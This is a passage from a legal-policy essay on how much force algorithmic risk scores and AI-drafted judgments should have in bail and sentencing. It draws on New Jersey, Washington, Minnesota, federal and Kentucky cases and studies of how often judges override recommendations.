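The trial judge noticed that Mercedes had not been on release when police arrested him. He reasoned that without this factor the recommendation in the drug case would have been for release, and he declined to follow the actual recommendation. Prosecutors objected that he had recalculated the score. The New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the judge on this point, although it was unclear whether he or the lawyers had the definition at the hearing. The courts later posted the definition online.

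The Court was more critical of the judge's other reasons. He gave little weight to nine missed court dates and discounted the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant, an issue that normally belongs to a later hearing. He also treated two drug convictions as one because Mercedes had received both sentences on the same day. The PSA's formula counts only one nonviolent conviction for a serious offense, but the Court said that a judge weighing the overall risk should not have merged the two without knowing more. The judge also mentioned "very significant issues" with the identification in the shooting but didn't say what they were. The Court could not tell how much these problems had affected the result, so it ordered a new decision and kept Mercedes in jail until then.

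Because the judge departed from the recommendation and gave reasons, the higher court could find both his mistakes and the one in the assessment. If he had agreed with the recommendation, nobody would have had to check how the score of 6 was reached.

### Explaining only departures

A rule that demands reasons only for departures scrutinizes the judge's disagreement but not the output. New Jersey avoids part of this problem. Section 2A:162-21 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023), requires written findings and reasons for every detention. Together with the duty to explain departures, this produces four situations:

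| Recommendation | Judge's order | What the Act requires in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release on the recommended conditions | The conditions, but no reasons for agreeing |
| Release | Detention | Findings and reasons for detention |
| Against release | Release | An explanation of the departure |
| Against release | Detention | Findings and reasons for detention |

The original rule weakened the protection in the last row. A judge who ordered detention had to give reasons but could cite the recommendation as the reason, while a judge who released a defendant had to find reasons in the case itself. The 2018 revision largely corrected this imbalance, because a recommendation based only on the charge can no longer support a detention order.

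The gap in the first row remains. If a records search misses a conviction and the recommendation is too lenient, the duty to explain departures does not prompt the judge to check the recommendation. Busy judges also have a reason to agree with recommendations about monitoring, since agreeing takes less writing and is less likely to lead to a remand.

*From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (Rengifo 2021) offers some evidence on how closely judges review recommendations, based on observations of 372 supervised-release hearings in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked for a departure from the recommended monitoring in 16 percent of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, increasing supervision. In 39 percent of cases, the judge showed at least one sign of reduced review, such as not openly communicating the risk scores and conditions to the defendant. The study had no comparison group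 of judges without a duty to explain, so it cannot show that the duty caused the reduced review.

Requiring judges to give reasons for every decision would treat following the recommendation and departing from it alike, but it would add considerable work. Pretrial services produced 54,633 assessments in 2024, according to the New Jersey Courts report for 2022 to 2024. A safeguard that requires less work would be for the judge to confirm the nine inputs with the defendant's lawyer at each hearing. This might have caught the error in Mercedes's case if the lawyer had the definitions of the inputs.

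### The return of sufficiency for gun charges

In June 2022, the New Jersey Legislature again allowed some recommendations to justify detention by themselves. *An Act concerning pretrial detention and amending P.L.2014, c.31* originally created a presumption of detention for certain gun crimes. Legislators replaced that presumption with a less direct rule. If the judge finds probable cause that the defendant committed one of those crimes, the mandatory recommendation against release may count as prima facie evidence.

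*Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2022), a directive from the head of the state's court administration, explains that this does not create a presumption of detention. The prosecutor still has to meet the clear and convincing standard, and the judge may consider anything else either side presents. No other recommendation against release may count as prima facie evidence.

According to the directive's revised framework, the new law covers not only a list of illegal weapons but also first-degree robbery when the defendant faces a separate firearm charge. Travis faced both charges. A defendant with the same charges and the same scores of 1 would now receive a recommendation that could support detention by itself.

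In 2018 the Court objected that its own rule conflicted with the Act, and the legislature removed that conflict by changing the Act. The other weakness remains, because the legislature dictates the recommendation and the judge may then treat it as evidence about the defendant, although it still adds no information beyond the charge. The Court did not rule on Travis's argument that the old rule violated due process, so its decision does not settle whether the new law is constitutional.

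The 2023 committee proposed going further than the gun law. Pretrial services would recommend revoking release for people who face a new charge while two earlier arrests are still open, and that recommendation would count as prima facie evidence. The case for treating the recommendation as sufficient is stronger here because it would rest on the person's record. Among released defendants in this group in 2021, police rearrested 51 percent of those whose cases began with a warrant and 60 percent of those whose cases began with a summons, compared with just under 20 percent of defendants with no pending charges. But many people in the group were not rearrested, so a judge would still need to look at the individual.

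The New Jersey State Law Library's *Legislative History Checklist* (2023) includes a law that removes one presumption of release for people charged with stealing a car within 90 days of an earlier arrest or conviction for the same kind of crime. The legislature did this without making a recommendation count as evidence, so the policy choice is easier to see and challenge.

Judges also detain people whom pretrial services recommended for release. An October form order from the New Jersey Appellate Division (2024) concerns a defendant who was detained even though the "release" recommendation is marked. The form lists the special gun-charge recommendation on a separate line, so a reviewing court can tell which kind of recommendation the trial judge had.

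The New Jersey Courts report for 2022 to 2024 describes a system that works reasonably well by its own measures. More than 90 percent of released defendants came to court in each year from 2021 to 2023. The share charged with a new indictable offense (New Jersey's term for a serious offense) while on release fell from 20.5 percent for people arrested in 2022 to 17.6 percent for those arrested in 2023. The report's outcome measures do not include how often judges depart from recommendations, in which direction, or why. Judges have had to explain departures in writing since 2017, so the courts could start by counting those explanations.

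## What counts as a legally sufficient reason to override

A New Jersey judge who departs from a recommendation must explain why, but the state has no list of acceptable explanations. A law that made the recommendation presumptively binding would need such a list, or at least a test. A judge might have six kinds of reason to override: a wrong input, a relevant fact outside the system's data, a case the system wasn't designed for, a mistake of law, mercy or equity, and disagreement with a policy built into the system. These differ greatly in how well they justify an override and in how easily a higher court can check them.

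### Six kinds of reason

The easiest reason to accept for overriding a score is a wrong input. If a records search attributes someone else's conviction to the defendant, the score describes the wrong person and nobody has a good argument for following it. A higher court can compare the input with the record and order staff to run the system again. The second run matters because correcting an error, such as removing one missed hearing from a long list, may leave the score unchanged, and the judge then needs another reason to override it. The judge in Mercedes's case reasoned this way when he worked out what the recommendation would have been without the mistaken pending charge.

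A relevant fact that the algorithm does not consider is harder to assess. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Meehl thought that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, so he meant this as a narrow exception. Anyone can verify a broken leg, the formula has no input for it, and it nearly rules out the trip. Few facts in a bail hearing are as decisive. A mother's promise to drive her son to court is not among the nine facts the PSA uses, but it only makes him more likely to appear.

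A statute could require the judge to find the new fact on evidence, confirm that none of the system's inputs already reflects it, and explain how it changes the prediction. A higher court could check the finding against the transcript and the inputs against the system's documentation, but the effect on the prediction would remain a matter of judgment.

Wrong inputs and missing facts seem to be common. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for simple formulas that reproduced the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In about 18 percent of cases, none of the magistrate's best formulas matched the actual decision. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and traced every mismatch to a form error, information from outside the county, or a detail missing from the data. One defendant said he had missed court because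 he was in custody elsewhere. Two family assault cases looked alike in the data, but one attack was far more violent. The formulas predicted magistrates' decisions rather than defendants' behavior, so the study cannot show that these details led to better decisions.

A case is outside the system's design if nobody has tested the system on people like this defendant, or for this use. For example, someone who has just arrived from another country may have very low scores because the local databases have no record of them. In such a case, the output should lose its binding force, and the judge should decide without it and without having to prove that the scores are wrong. A higher court can check whether a case is outside the design if developers have to publish the system's purpose and the groups they tested it on.

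A mistake of law must always be enough to override the software. If software applies a repealed statute and the judge has to follow it, the programmers have in effect changed the law. Appeal courts already decide legal questions afresh, so they need no new standard of review, but someone has to find the mistake. That is easier in a draft judgment, which usually states the rule it applies, than in a calculation, where the only sign of a legal error may be a wrong total.

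Equity means departing from a rule to avoid an injustice that its drafters did not foresee. Mercy means leniency out of compassion. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein criticize unwanted variation between decisions and suggest that freedom to depart from rules produces it. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas replies that this depends on whether there are objective reasons to depart and whether judges reliably recognize them. He adds that the law can include mercy in its own rules, as sentencing guidelines do when they treat repentance as a ground for leniency.

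Tasioulas is right that mercy can be a proper reason to override, but a higher court will struggle to tell whether judges reliably recognize when it is warranted. The court can confirm that a defendant is caring for a dying parent, but not how many months this should take off the sentence. A workable rule would accept mercy wherever the law already allows the judge to be lenient, and would require the judge to name the fact that calls for it.

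Disagreement with policy is easy to recognize because the reason applies equally to every similar case. A judge who thinks a framework detains too many people on robbery charges would override it for every such defendant. If this disagreement were a sufficient reason, each judge could substitute their own framework, and the output would no longer be binding. The objection to such overrides is weaker if the policy lacks democratic authority, for example because a software vendor chose the threshold for "high risk."

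### "Substantial and compelling" reasons

State sentencing guidelines set a standard range from the offense and the defendant's record, much as a scoring tool would, and for decades they have applied a demanding test for departing from it. Washington's *RCW 9.94A.535 Departures from the guidelines* allows a sentence outside the range only for "substantial and compelling reasons," which the judge must set out in written findings. Judges may add to the statute's list of mitigating reasons, which includes duress and provocation by the victim, but the list of aggravating reasons is mostly closed, and a jury must normally find the facts behind them. A law on algorithmic judgments could likewise accept a wider range of reasons for leniency than for severity.

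The Washington Supreme Court (2005) applied the test strictly in *State v. Law*. Angela Law pleaded guilty to second-degree theft, and her long record gave a range of 22 to 29 months. The trial judge imposed six months, four of them as community service. She was staying off drugs, helping others in her recovery program and making progress toward regaining her son from foster care. The appeal turned on the second of three questions that Washington courts ask about a departure:

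1. Does the evidence support the judge's reasons? The higher court corrects only clear errors.
2. Do those reasons justify a departure? The higher court decides this afresh.
3. Is the sentence clearly too long or too short? The higher court asks whether the judge abused his or her discretion.

A reason can justify a departure only if the legislature did not already consider it when setting the range and it distinguishes the crime from others in the same category. The reasons offered in Law's case met neither requirement. The legislature had already weighed rehabilitation and public expense, and her family life did not make the theft less serious. The court recognized her "genuine and commendable effort" but sent her back for resentencing within the range.

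The ban on reusing what the legislature already considered adapts well to software. If age is already an input, a judge should not cite a defendant's youth as a reason to override. Requiring the reason to distinguish the crime works poorly for predictions, because a fact can be predictive without bearing on the offense. In Meehl's example, a broken leg greatly affects whether somebody will go out, but it has nothing to do with how serious an offense was. For a risk score, the new fact should have to bear on the predicted event.

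Minnesota's sentencing guidelines are presumptively binding, although the text published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes calls them "advisory to the court." The text allows departures only for substantial and compelling circumstances that the judge can identify and articulate. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2024) reads this to mean that judges must otherwise sentence within the range.

In *State v. Bellanger*, a trial judge imposed 48 months for a robbery with a presumptive sentence of 30, mainly because he thought 30 too lenient. He also complained that people made too much of "regularity and conformity in sentencing." In 1981, the Minnesota Supreme Court reduced the sentence to 30 months and held that general disagreement with the guidelines, or with the policy behind them, does not justify a departure.

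A reason can also be sufficient for one change but not another. According to the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Offender-Related and Offense-Related Reasons for Departures*, courts have historically accepted reasons about the offender only for changing the type of sentence. Remorse, for example, might support probation instead of prison, but not a shorter prison term. Draft wording for the guidelines would have let judges ask whether the reason "reasonably and logically" supports the particular departure. That test is also better for algorithmic judgments, because a fact that makes flight less likely may have no bearing on the risk of violence.

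### *Gall* and *Kimbrough*

The federal guidelines, by contrast, have been advisory since 2005. Brian Gall, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gall v. United States* (2007), had helped sell ecstasy for about seven months as a college student. He then left the conspiracy, stopped using drugs, graduated and started a business. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that a sentence without prison was a 100 percent departure from the guidelines and so required extraordinary circumstances.

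The Supreme Court restored the sentence. It pointed out that probation is always a 100 percent departure, whether the range is one month or a hundred years, and that nobody knows what percentage to assign to leaving a conspiracy. A major departure needs a stronger justification than a minor one, but appeals courts may not demand extraordinary circumstances or apply a formula. They review every sentence for abuse of discretion. Gall's rehabilitation and family support helped justify his sentence, while similar facts could not help Angela Law, mainly because the range had different legal force in the two cases.

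In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a judge could sentence below the guidelines because he disagreed with their policy. The guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder. Derrick Kimbrough's range was 228 to 270 months, including five years for a firearm. For the same amount of powder, it would have been 97 to 106 months. The judge called the crack guidelines "disproportionate and unjust" and imposed 180 months, the lowest sentence the statute allowed. An appeals court held that a sentence based on disagreement with the ratio was automatically unreasonable, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

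According to the opinion, a departure may deserve the greatest respect when the judge finds that a case falls outside the "heartland" the guidelines were meant to cover, while closer review may be appropriate when a judge rejects the policy in an ordinary case. The crack ratio did not call for closer review because the Sentencing Commission had taken it from a 1986 statute instead of studying past sentences as it usually did, and had later criticized it. The same approach would suit algorithmic judgments. A threshold that its designers tested and published should be harder to reject than one they copied from elsewhere and never examined.

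### Treating doctors and court-appointed experts

Social Security law once gave binding force to the opinion of a claimant's own doctor. NOSSCR's *Development of the Treating Source Rule 1979 1991* (2025), a memorandum from an organization of claimants' representatives, explains that federal courts developed the rule and the Social Security Administration wrote it into its regulations in 1991. Under the regulations, the treating doctor's opinion on the nature and severity of an impairment had "controlling weight" if accepted clinical and laboratory techniques supported it well and it was not inconsistent with other substantial evidence. Under an agency ruling, such an opinion "must be adopted." An opinion that failed either condition lost its controlling weight, but the official could still adopt it after considering other factors. The agency also promised to give good reasons for the weight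 it chose.

Under this rule, an opinion was binding only if it met certain conditions. Under a similar law for software, an output would bind the judge only if the method was sound for this kind of case and no other substantial evidence contradicted the result. This would often favor the litigant, because "substantial evidence" means only enough for a reasonable person to accept, so one good contrary report might stop the output from binding the judge.

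The reason for trusting treating doctors does not apply to software, however. Their opinions received weight under the regulation because they could add something that test results and brief examinations did not show, while a risk score depends entirely on records. The Social Security Administration's *§ 416.920c. How we consider and articulate medical opinions* also no longer gives any medical opinion controlling weight in claims filed on or after March 27, 2017.

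Judges in many civil-law countries appoint experts themselves and then weigh their reports. A German judge who departs from the expert's report must explain why and show enough understanding of the subject to disagree, but can also order a new report. Swiss courts are stricter and require compelling grounds, such as a contradiction in the report, to depart from it on a technical question. Being able to order a second report would also help a judge who doubts a program's output and would otherwise have to follow it or guess. But judges often learn enough to disagree by questioning a human expert in court, which they can't do with a program that returns only a score.

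### A tenant's deposit under three thresholds

An invented small-claims case shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A tenant sues for the return of her $1,500 deposit, and the landlord wants to keep some of it for a ruined carpet. The law lets him deduct the carpet's remaining value if the tenant ruined it and he sent her an itemized bill within 30 days of her moving out. The court's software assumes that carpets last ten years. This one cost $1,800 and was five years old, so the software puts the loss at $900 and recommends that the landlord return $600. The judge wants to return the full $1,500 and drafts five alternative reasons:

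1. "Having considered all the circumstances, I find for the tenant."
2. "The key receipt shows that she moved out on April 1, but the software used May 1. The landlord sent his bill on May 20, which was too late."
3. "A neighbor testified today that a leaking pipe ruined the carpet. The landlord denies it, but I believe the neighbor."
4. "I find the landlord's photographs less convincing than the software did."
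5. "Tenants should never have to pay for a carpet more than four years old."

The weakest threshold lets a judge override the algorithm's output for any stated reason. The middle one requires a good reason, which must be specific to the case, supported by the evidence and not already reflected in the output. Under the strictest, the judge must follow the output unless it is clearly wrong, and an output that a reasonable judge could have reached is not clearly wrong.

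| Draft reason | Any stated reason | Good reason | Clear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the circumstances | Doubtful, since it names no reason | Fails | Fails |
| Wrong move-out date | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Neighbor's testimony | Passes | Passes | Probably fails, since a reasonable judge could believe the landlord |
| Photographs | Passes | Fails, unless the judge identifies a flaw in them | Fails |
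| Carpets over four years old | Passes | Fails, since it would apply to every tenant | Fails |

The wrong date meets every threshold for an override because the landlord sent his bill 49 days after the tenant left, and the law allows no deduction after that long. The neighbor's testimony shows why clear error is a poor threshold for software. Appeal courts apply it to a trial judge's findings partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses and they did not. Here only the judge heard the neighbor, yet under this threshold the judge would have to sign a ruling based on a version of events he or she does not believe.

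Requiring a good reason avoids that result and still stops judges from overriding the output on policy grounds. Its weak point is the photographs, where a determined judge can usually find some flaw to mention. The threshold therefore works only if higher courts ask whether the flaw could have changed the outcome.

### Outputs with no reasons or with generated reasons

Lawyers usually rebut a decision by attacking the reasons for it, but a complex model may give only a score, with no table of points like the PSA's. A party can still challenge the inputs, the legal rule or the system's suitability for the case. If those challenges fail, the judge can only rebut the conclusion, by showing that the evidence supports a different one. The law should accept this as a sufficient reason to override. If it required proof of an error inside the system, an opaque output would be harder to override than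 a transparent one, and developers would gain from secrecy.

Generated reasons, like those in a machine-drafted judgment, may not reflect how the system reached its result. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes faithful explanations, which do, from those that are merely plausible. One common method of explaining a model is to change the input slightly, record how the output changes and report the features that seem to matter most. Such methods can produce plausible but contradictory explanations of the same model. A litigant given an unfaithful explanation may spend the hearing attacking a factor that barely affected the result.

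Tasioulas argues that a justification should have helped cause the decision, and calls one added afterward a kind of "fool's gold." He contrasts this with law professor Eugene Volokh's view that an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for the result. The disagreement affects overrides. Suppose a draft judgment calls a witness unreliable because her dates conflict, and she proves that they do not. If the dates never affected the output, a second run may reach the same conclusion and cite her friendship with the plaintiff instead. The party challenging the draft would have to rebut one generated reason after another.

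A sensible rule would judge the output only by the reasons first given for it. If a party disproves a reason that the conclusion needs, the output loses its presumptive force and the judge decides afresh. American courts have generally treated government agencies similarly since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), upholding a decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. Under the proposed rule, a court can check the stated reasons against the record without knowing what caused the output, so Volokh's approach becomes workable for most errors. The rule would not reveal a system whose stated reasons are sound but whose output actually depends on something improper, such as a pattern linked to race. Detecting that requires testing the system on many cases, which a single litigant can rarely do.

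Invented facts need particular attention. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses Nevada's plan to use a Google system in unemployment benefit appeals, hoping to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The system recommends a decision based on the hearing transcript and documents. A human referee either signs the decision or revises it, in which case the agency investigates the discrepancy. Critics note that a court cannot later substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so the referee may be the last person able to correct an invented fact. Pasquale suggests requiring the referee to check every factual statement and every finding about a witness's credibility.

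### Boilerplate and appeals against a refusal to override

Judges under pressure to give reasons may fall back on stock wording that would fit any case. In *Gall*, the U.S. Supreme Court required an explanation full enough for "meaningful appellate review." A higher court can check whether the same sentence could be used unchanged in another case. If it could, it does not explain this decision. The usual remedy is to send the case back. In the litigation behind *Blanton v. Saul*, a magistrate judge recommended this for a disability claim, partly because the agency's judge had not given good reasons for denying the treating doctor's opinion controlling weight. C.W.'s case went back for a similar defect.

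Judges who follow the output often need no written reasons. In *State of Minnesota v. Dennis Ervin Carter*, the appeal court held that a judge who imposed the presumptive sentence did not have to explain it in writing. Washington goes further, because the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9.94A.585 Which sentences appealable* lets either side appeal a sentence only if it falls outside the standard range. The prosecutor could therefore challenge Angela Law's six-month sentence, but she could not have appealed a 29-month sentence as too long.

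Washington's courts have made a narrow exception that lets a defendant challenge a judge's refusal to exercise discretion, or reliance on an improper ground, but not the sentence itself (Washington Court of Appeals, 2013). In *State v. Grayson* (2005), the Washington Supreme Court held that every defendant may ask for a lower sentence and have the judge actually consider it, so a judge who refuses to consider a whole category of requests commits a reversible error. In another appeal, posted by Washington Courts, the sentencing judge had told the defendant, "I don't feel that the law allows me to do much different." A remark like that gives the defendant something to appeal, but a judge could reach the same result without making it.

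Under these rules, a sufficient reason allows a judge to depart but does not require it. In *State v. Schaeffer*, a Minnesota appeal court confirmed that a judge may impose the presumptive sentence even when there are grounds to depart from it. That discretion is reasonable when the reason for departing is mercy, which nobody can claim as a right. But if a wrong input changed the output, the judge should have to correct the error. Otherwise, a judge could knowingly detain one person on the basis of another's record.

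A law on binding outputs should let a party appeal when a judge refuses to correct an alleged wrong input or mistake of law, or rejects a claim that the system does not suit the case. A higher court can check these claims against the record and the system's documentation. When a judge refuses mercy, the higher court could review only whether the judge considered the request.

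## Legal force compared with practical force

The legal force of an output is what the rules require a judge to do with it, and its practical force is how much it changes decisions. Critics of advisory tools often claim that advice binds in practice, because a busy judge will sign whatever the software recommends. Supporters of presumptions tend to assume that judges will comply because the law tells them to. Kentucky's 2011 bail reform offers a test of both claims, because researchers have measured what judges there did before and after it.

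### What Kentucky judges had to record

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after the state's jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade. Its main bail section, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), by default bars judges from requiring upfront payment from low- and moderate-risk defendants. If a defendant poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is not likely to be dangerous, the court "shall order" release on the defendant's own recognizance or on an unsecured bond, a promise to pay later if the defendant breaks the terms. A moderate-risk defendant gets the same release, but the court must consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing.

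The duty created by "shall order" depends on how risky the defendant is, which the judge decides, so it binds the judge less than the wording suggests. The 2011 section does not mention the risk score. The bill defined the assessment tool elsewhere, and Preston (2011), in *Pretrial Release and HB463*, a commentary for the state's public defenders, took use of the tool to be compulsory. A later version of the Kentucky Revised Statutes expressly requires the court to consider the assessment. Neither version makes the score conclusive about risk, so a judge who is told that a defendant is low risk but finds that the defendant is likely to flee can decide that the default does not apply.

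The main section requires written reasons only when a judge refuses to release a defendant under the bail credit, which credited defendants held on money bail with $100 for each day in jail. A companion section, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* (2011), requires a written order when a judge refuses release to a defendant whose drug charge may lead to presumptive probation. For other defendants, neither section requires a written reason for setting money bail against the default. In practice judges did give a reason, but according to Albright a few words over the phone to a court officer, such as "flight risk," were enough.

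Kentucky therefore had something close to a comply-or-explain rule, with explanations too short for a higher court to examine. Preston predicted that most courts that kept their old habits would either violate the law or end up "bending the new laws to fit their current practices," and he urged defense lawyers to appeal early and often. He also told them to compare bail amounts before and after the law, because a court that suddenly raised its usual bail for an offense from $5,000 to $25,000 might be trying to cancel out the daily credit.

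### Four points instead of thirty-seven

In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky's results with what full compliance would have produced. Before the reform, 63 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before trial. If judges had always followed the default, all of them would have been released, a rise of 37 percentage points. The actual rate rose 4 points, to 67 percent, and fell below its starting level within a couple of years. Stevenson's law review article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) gives the 63 and 67 percent figures for all defendants. The discrepancy matters little, because about 90 percent of the cases in Albright's data were low or moderate risk.

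The median judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. The same rule applied statewide, but a defendant's chances of such release still depended heavily on the judge. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent of these defendants and others almost never did.

These figures are evidence against the claim that a presumption makes judges comply, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a strong presumption, because Kentucky judges did not need the kind of legally sufficient reason that Washington and Minnesota require for departing from a sentencing range.

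The default was also a very large change. Albright calculates that judges had set bail without money in only 32 percent of cases before the law, while the new default covered 90 percent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to limit the default to scores below 4 on a 24-point scale, but it chose scores below 14. A default that matched existing practice would have led to far fewer overrides but changed very little. A high override rate can therefore reflect how much the legislature tried to change rather than judges ignoring the policy.

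### Adding a recommendation to a score judges already had

Albright asked whether the recommendation changed judges' decisions at all. Kentucky is unusually suitable for studying this because the scores were in use before the recommendations. An officer totaled the points from twelve yes-or-no questions and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer could tell the judge whether the defendant was low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but did not give the number. The defendant was not on the call, no prosecutor had reviewed the charge, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

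The 2011 law kept the existing risk scoring and added a recommendation that low- and moderate-risk defendants be released without money bail. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so Albright used them as a comparison group. The analysis covered about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offenses for which the same law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a starting rate of 31 percent.

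She then compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, who pose nearly the same risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get bail without money. Part of that gap came from differences other than the recommendation, since a defendant with 13 points also had the milder label "moderate" and was less likely to have a felony record. Those differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points.

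One complication remained. The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing the label for the first time. To find out how many, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and only the label changes. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If all judges respond to labels in the same way, they must have been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). The remaining 20 percent could have inflated her estimate, so she corrected it:

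R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

Here R is the effect of the recommendation in percentage points, and L is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high." The data limit L to between 0 and 8.1, which puts R between 4.6 and 6.2. Just above the line, 16 percent of defendants got bail without money, so the recommendation increases that share by 30 to 40 percent, or about five or six more people in every hundred.

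A simpler check gave a similar result. Some defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors, so the label "low risk" gave the judge no new information. Bail without money still became 14 to 15 percentage points more common for them, from a starting rate of 66 percent.

The study is convincing evidence that changing the recommendation can change decisions when the prediction stays the same. However, its data cover less than three months before the law, so its estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. What Albright calls a recommendation was also part of a statute worded as a command, and judges were expected to give a reason for departing from it. Her estimate combines the effects of the suggestion, the command and the small effort of explaining, so it cannot show what a suggestion alone would have done. The daily credit started at the same time and may also have affected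 how judges used money bail, since an eligible defendant could now work off a small amount in a few days.

### How both findings can be true

The two studies use different yardsticks and measure different things.

| Low- and moderate-risk defendants | Before the law | After the law | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before trial (Stevenson and Doleac) | 63% | 67% | 100% |
| Given bail without money (Albright) | 31% | About 46%, from the estimated effect | 100% |

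The effect Albright found is large compared with past practice, but it closes only about a fifth of the gap between that practice and full compliance. A recommendation can change many decisions even if judges still override it in most cases. Her average and the median judge's 37 percent come from different samples, so the two figures need not match.

Bail without money also rose more than release did. A defendant who can pay $500 is released under either kind of bail, so dropping the money requirement changes the bail figures but not the release figures. Kentucky judges could also soften the terms later, because the officer told the court if a defendant had not paid within 24 hours. If many defendants who benefited from the recommendation would have been released anyway, a 15-point change in bail could easily produce only a 4-point change in release. Neither study measures how many such defendants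 there were.

On this evidence, the recommendation had practical force, but much less than the words "shall order" imply. It did not bind judges in practice, since most rejected it more often than they followed it.

### Blame for a bad outcome

Why would a recommendation matter to judges who already knew the risk level? Albright's answer is that it lowers the price of a mistake. In her model, a judge compares two risks to his or her own reputation and sets money bail when

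P(detained) × blame for detaining < P(misconduct) × blame for releasing.

Suppose that money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping a defendant in jail, for which the judge expects 2 units of blame. Release without money bail has a 20 percent chance of leading to misconduct (a new arrest or a missed hearing), for which the judge expects 6 units. The expected blame is 1.0 for money bail and 1.2 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can point to the legislature when misconduct occurs. Once this reduces the blame for misconduct from 6 units to 4, the expected blame for release falls to 0.8 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the estimated risk is still 20 percent.

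Kentucky judges who already heard the risk levels made more lenient decisions after the law took effect. This fits the blame theory better than the view that recommendations matter only as information, although Albright did not observe blame directly. Judges may instead have accepted that the legislature was entitled to decide how much risk to tolerate, or they may have obeyed the statute when they had no particular objection.

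She does offer some anecdotes about blame. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment.

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess had worked out a more general version of this idea in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In their model, the person deciding treats the recommendation as a default action and has a reason not to depart from it, even if it has not changed what they believe about the case. They might fear an audit, or they might be loss averse, feeling a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Such decision-makers follow recommendations too readily, and McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a designer can sometimes get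 better decisions by withholding the recommendation. Albright suggests that a recommendation can also help when judges worry too much about one kind of error, by bringing their incentives closer to the policy's aims.

The blame theory also implies that recommendations to detain have more practical force than recommendations to release. Stevenson and Doleac observe that voters are thought to punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but may not notice when the judge jails someone harmless. This puts pressure on judges to detain, which a recommendation to detain reinforces and a recommendation to release must overcome. Kentucky's law recommended only leniency, so its override rate is a poor guide to how often judges would override a recommendation to detain.

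### Other judges and officials

Virginia tried a similar reform at sentencing. In 2002 it adopted a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25 percent of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could divert them from prison to probation, community sanctions or, for some, a shorter jail term. According to Stevenson and Doleac, following the tool every time could have raised the diversion rate by up to 25 percent, but the rate fell from 34 to 33 percent. The median judge diverted about 40 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion, the strictest judges about 20 percent and the most lenient almost 70 percent. Some judges may have lacked local alternatives to jail, although diversion was also low in many of the most populous counties.

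Brandon Garrett and John Monahan also studied Virginia, and report in *Judging Risk* that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely. The judges they surveyed were quite divided about whether it belonged in sentencing. Garrett and Monahan argue that part of the problem is legal, because criminal justice lacks the detailed rules that other fields have on what an assessment should contain, how experts should check it and how courts should review its use.

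Advisory numbers can still affect sentences, even when they are wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed. The mistakes did not change the cases themselves, so the recommendations must have had some influence on the judges.

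Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for it in their 2026 review and found no sign that judges treat risk tools as a shortcut. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A meta-analysis of 22 field studies found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, the risk tool's influence appears to have declined over time.

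The review puts particular weight on the first randomized trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but made errors about reoffending at about the same rate as judges who did not receive them. The 70 percent figure is easy to misread as deference. A judge who would have released the defendant anyway also "follows" a recommendation to release, so agreement alone is no measure of influence. Influence can only be seen by comparing decisions made with the recommendation and without it. (Whether overrides make outcomes better or worse is a separate question.)

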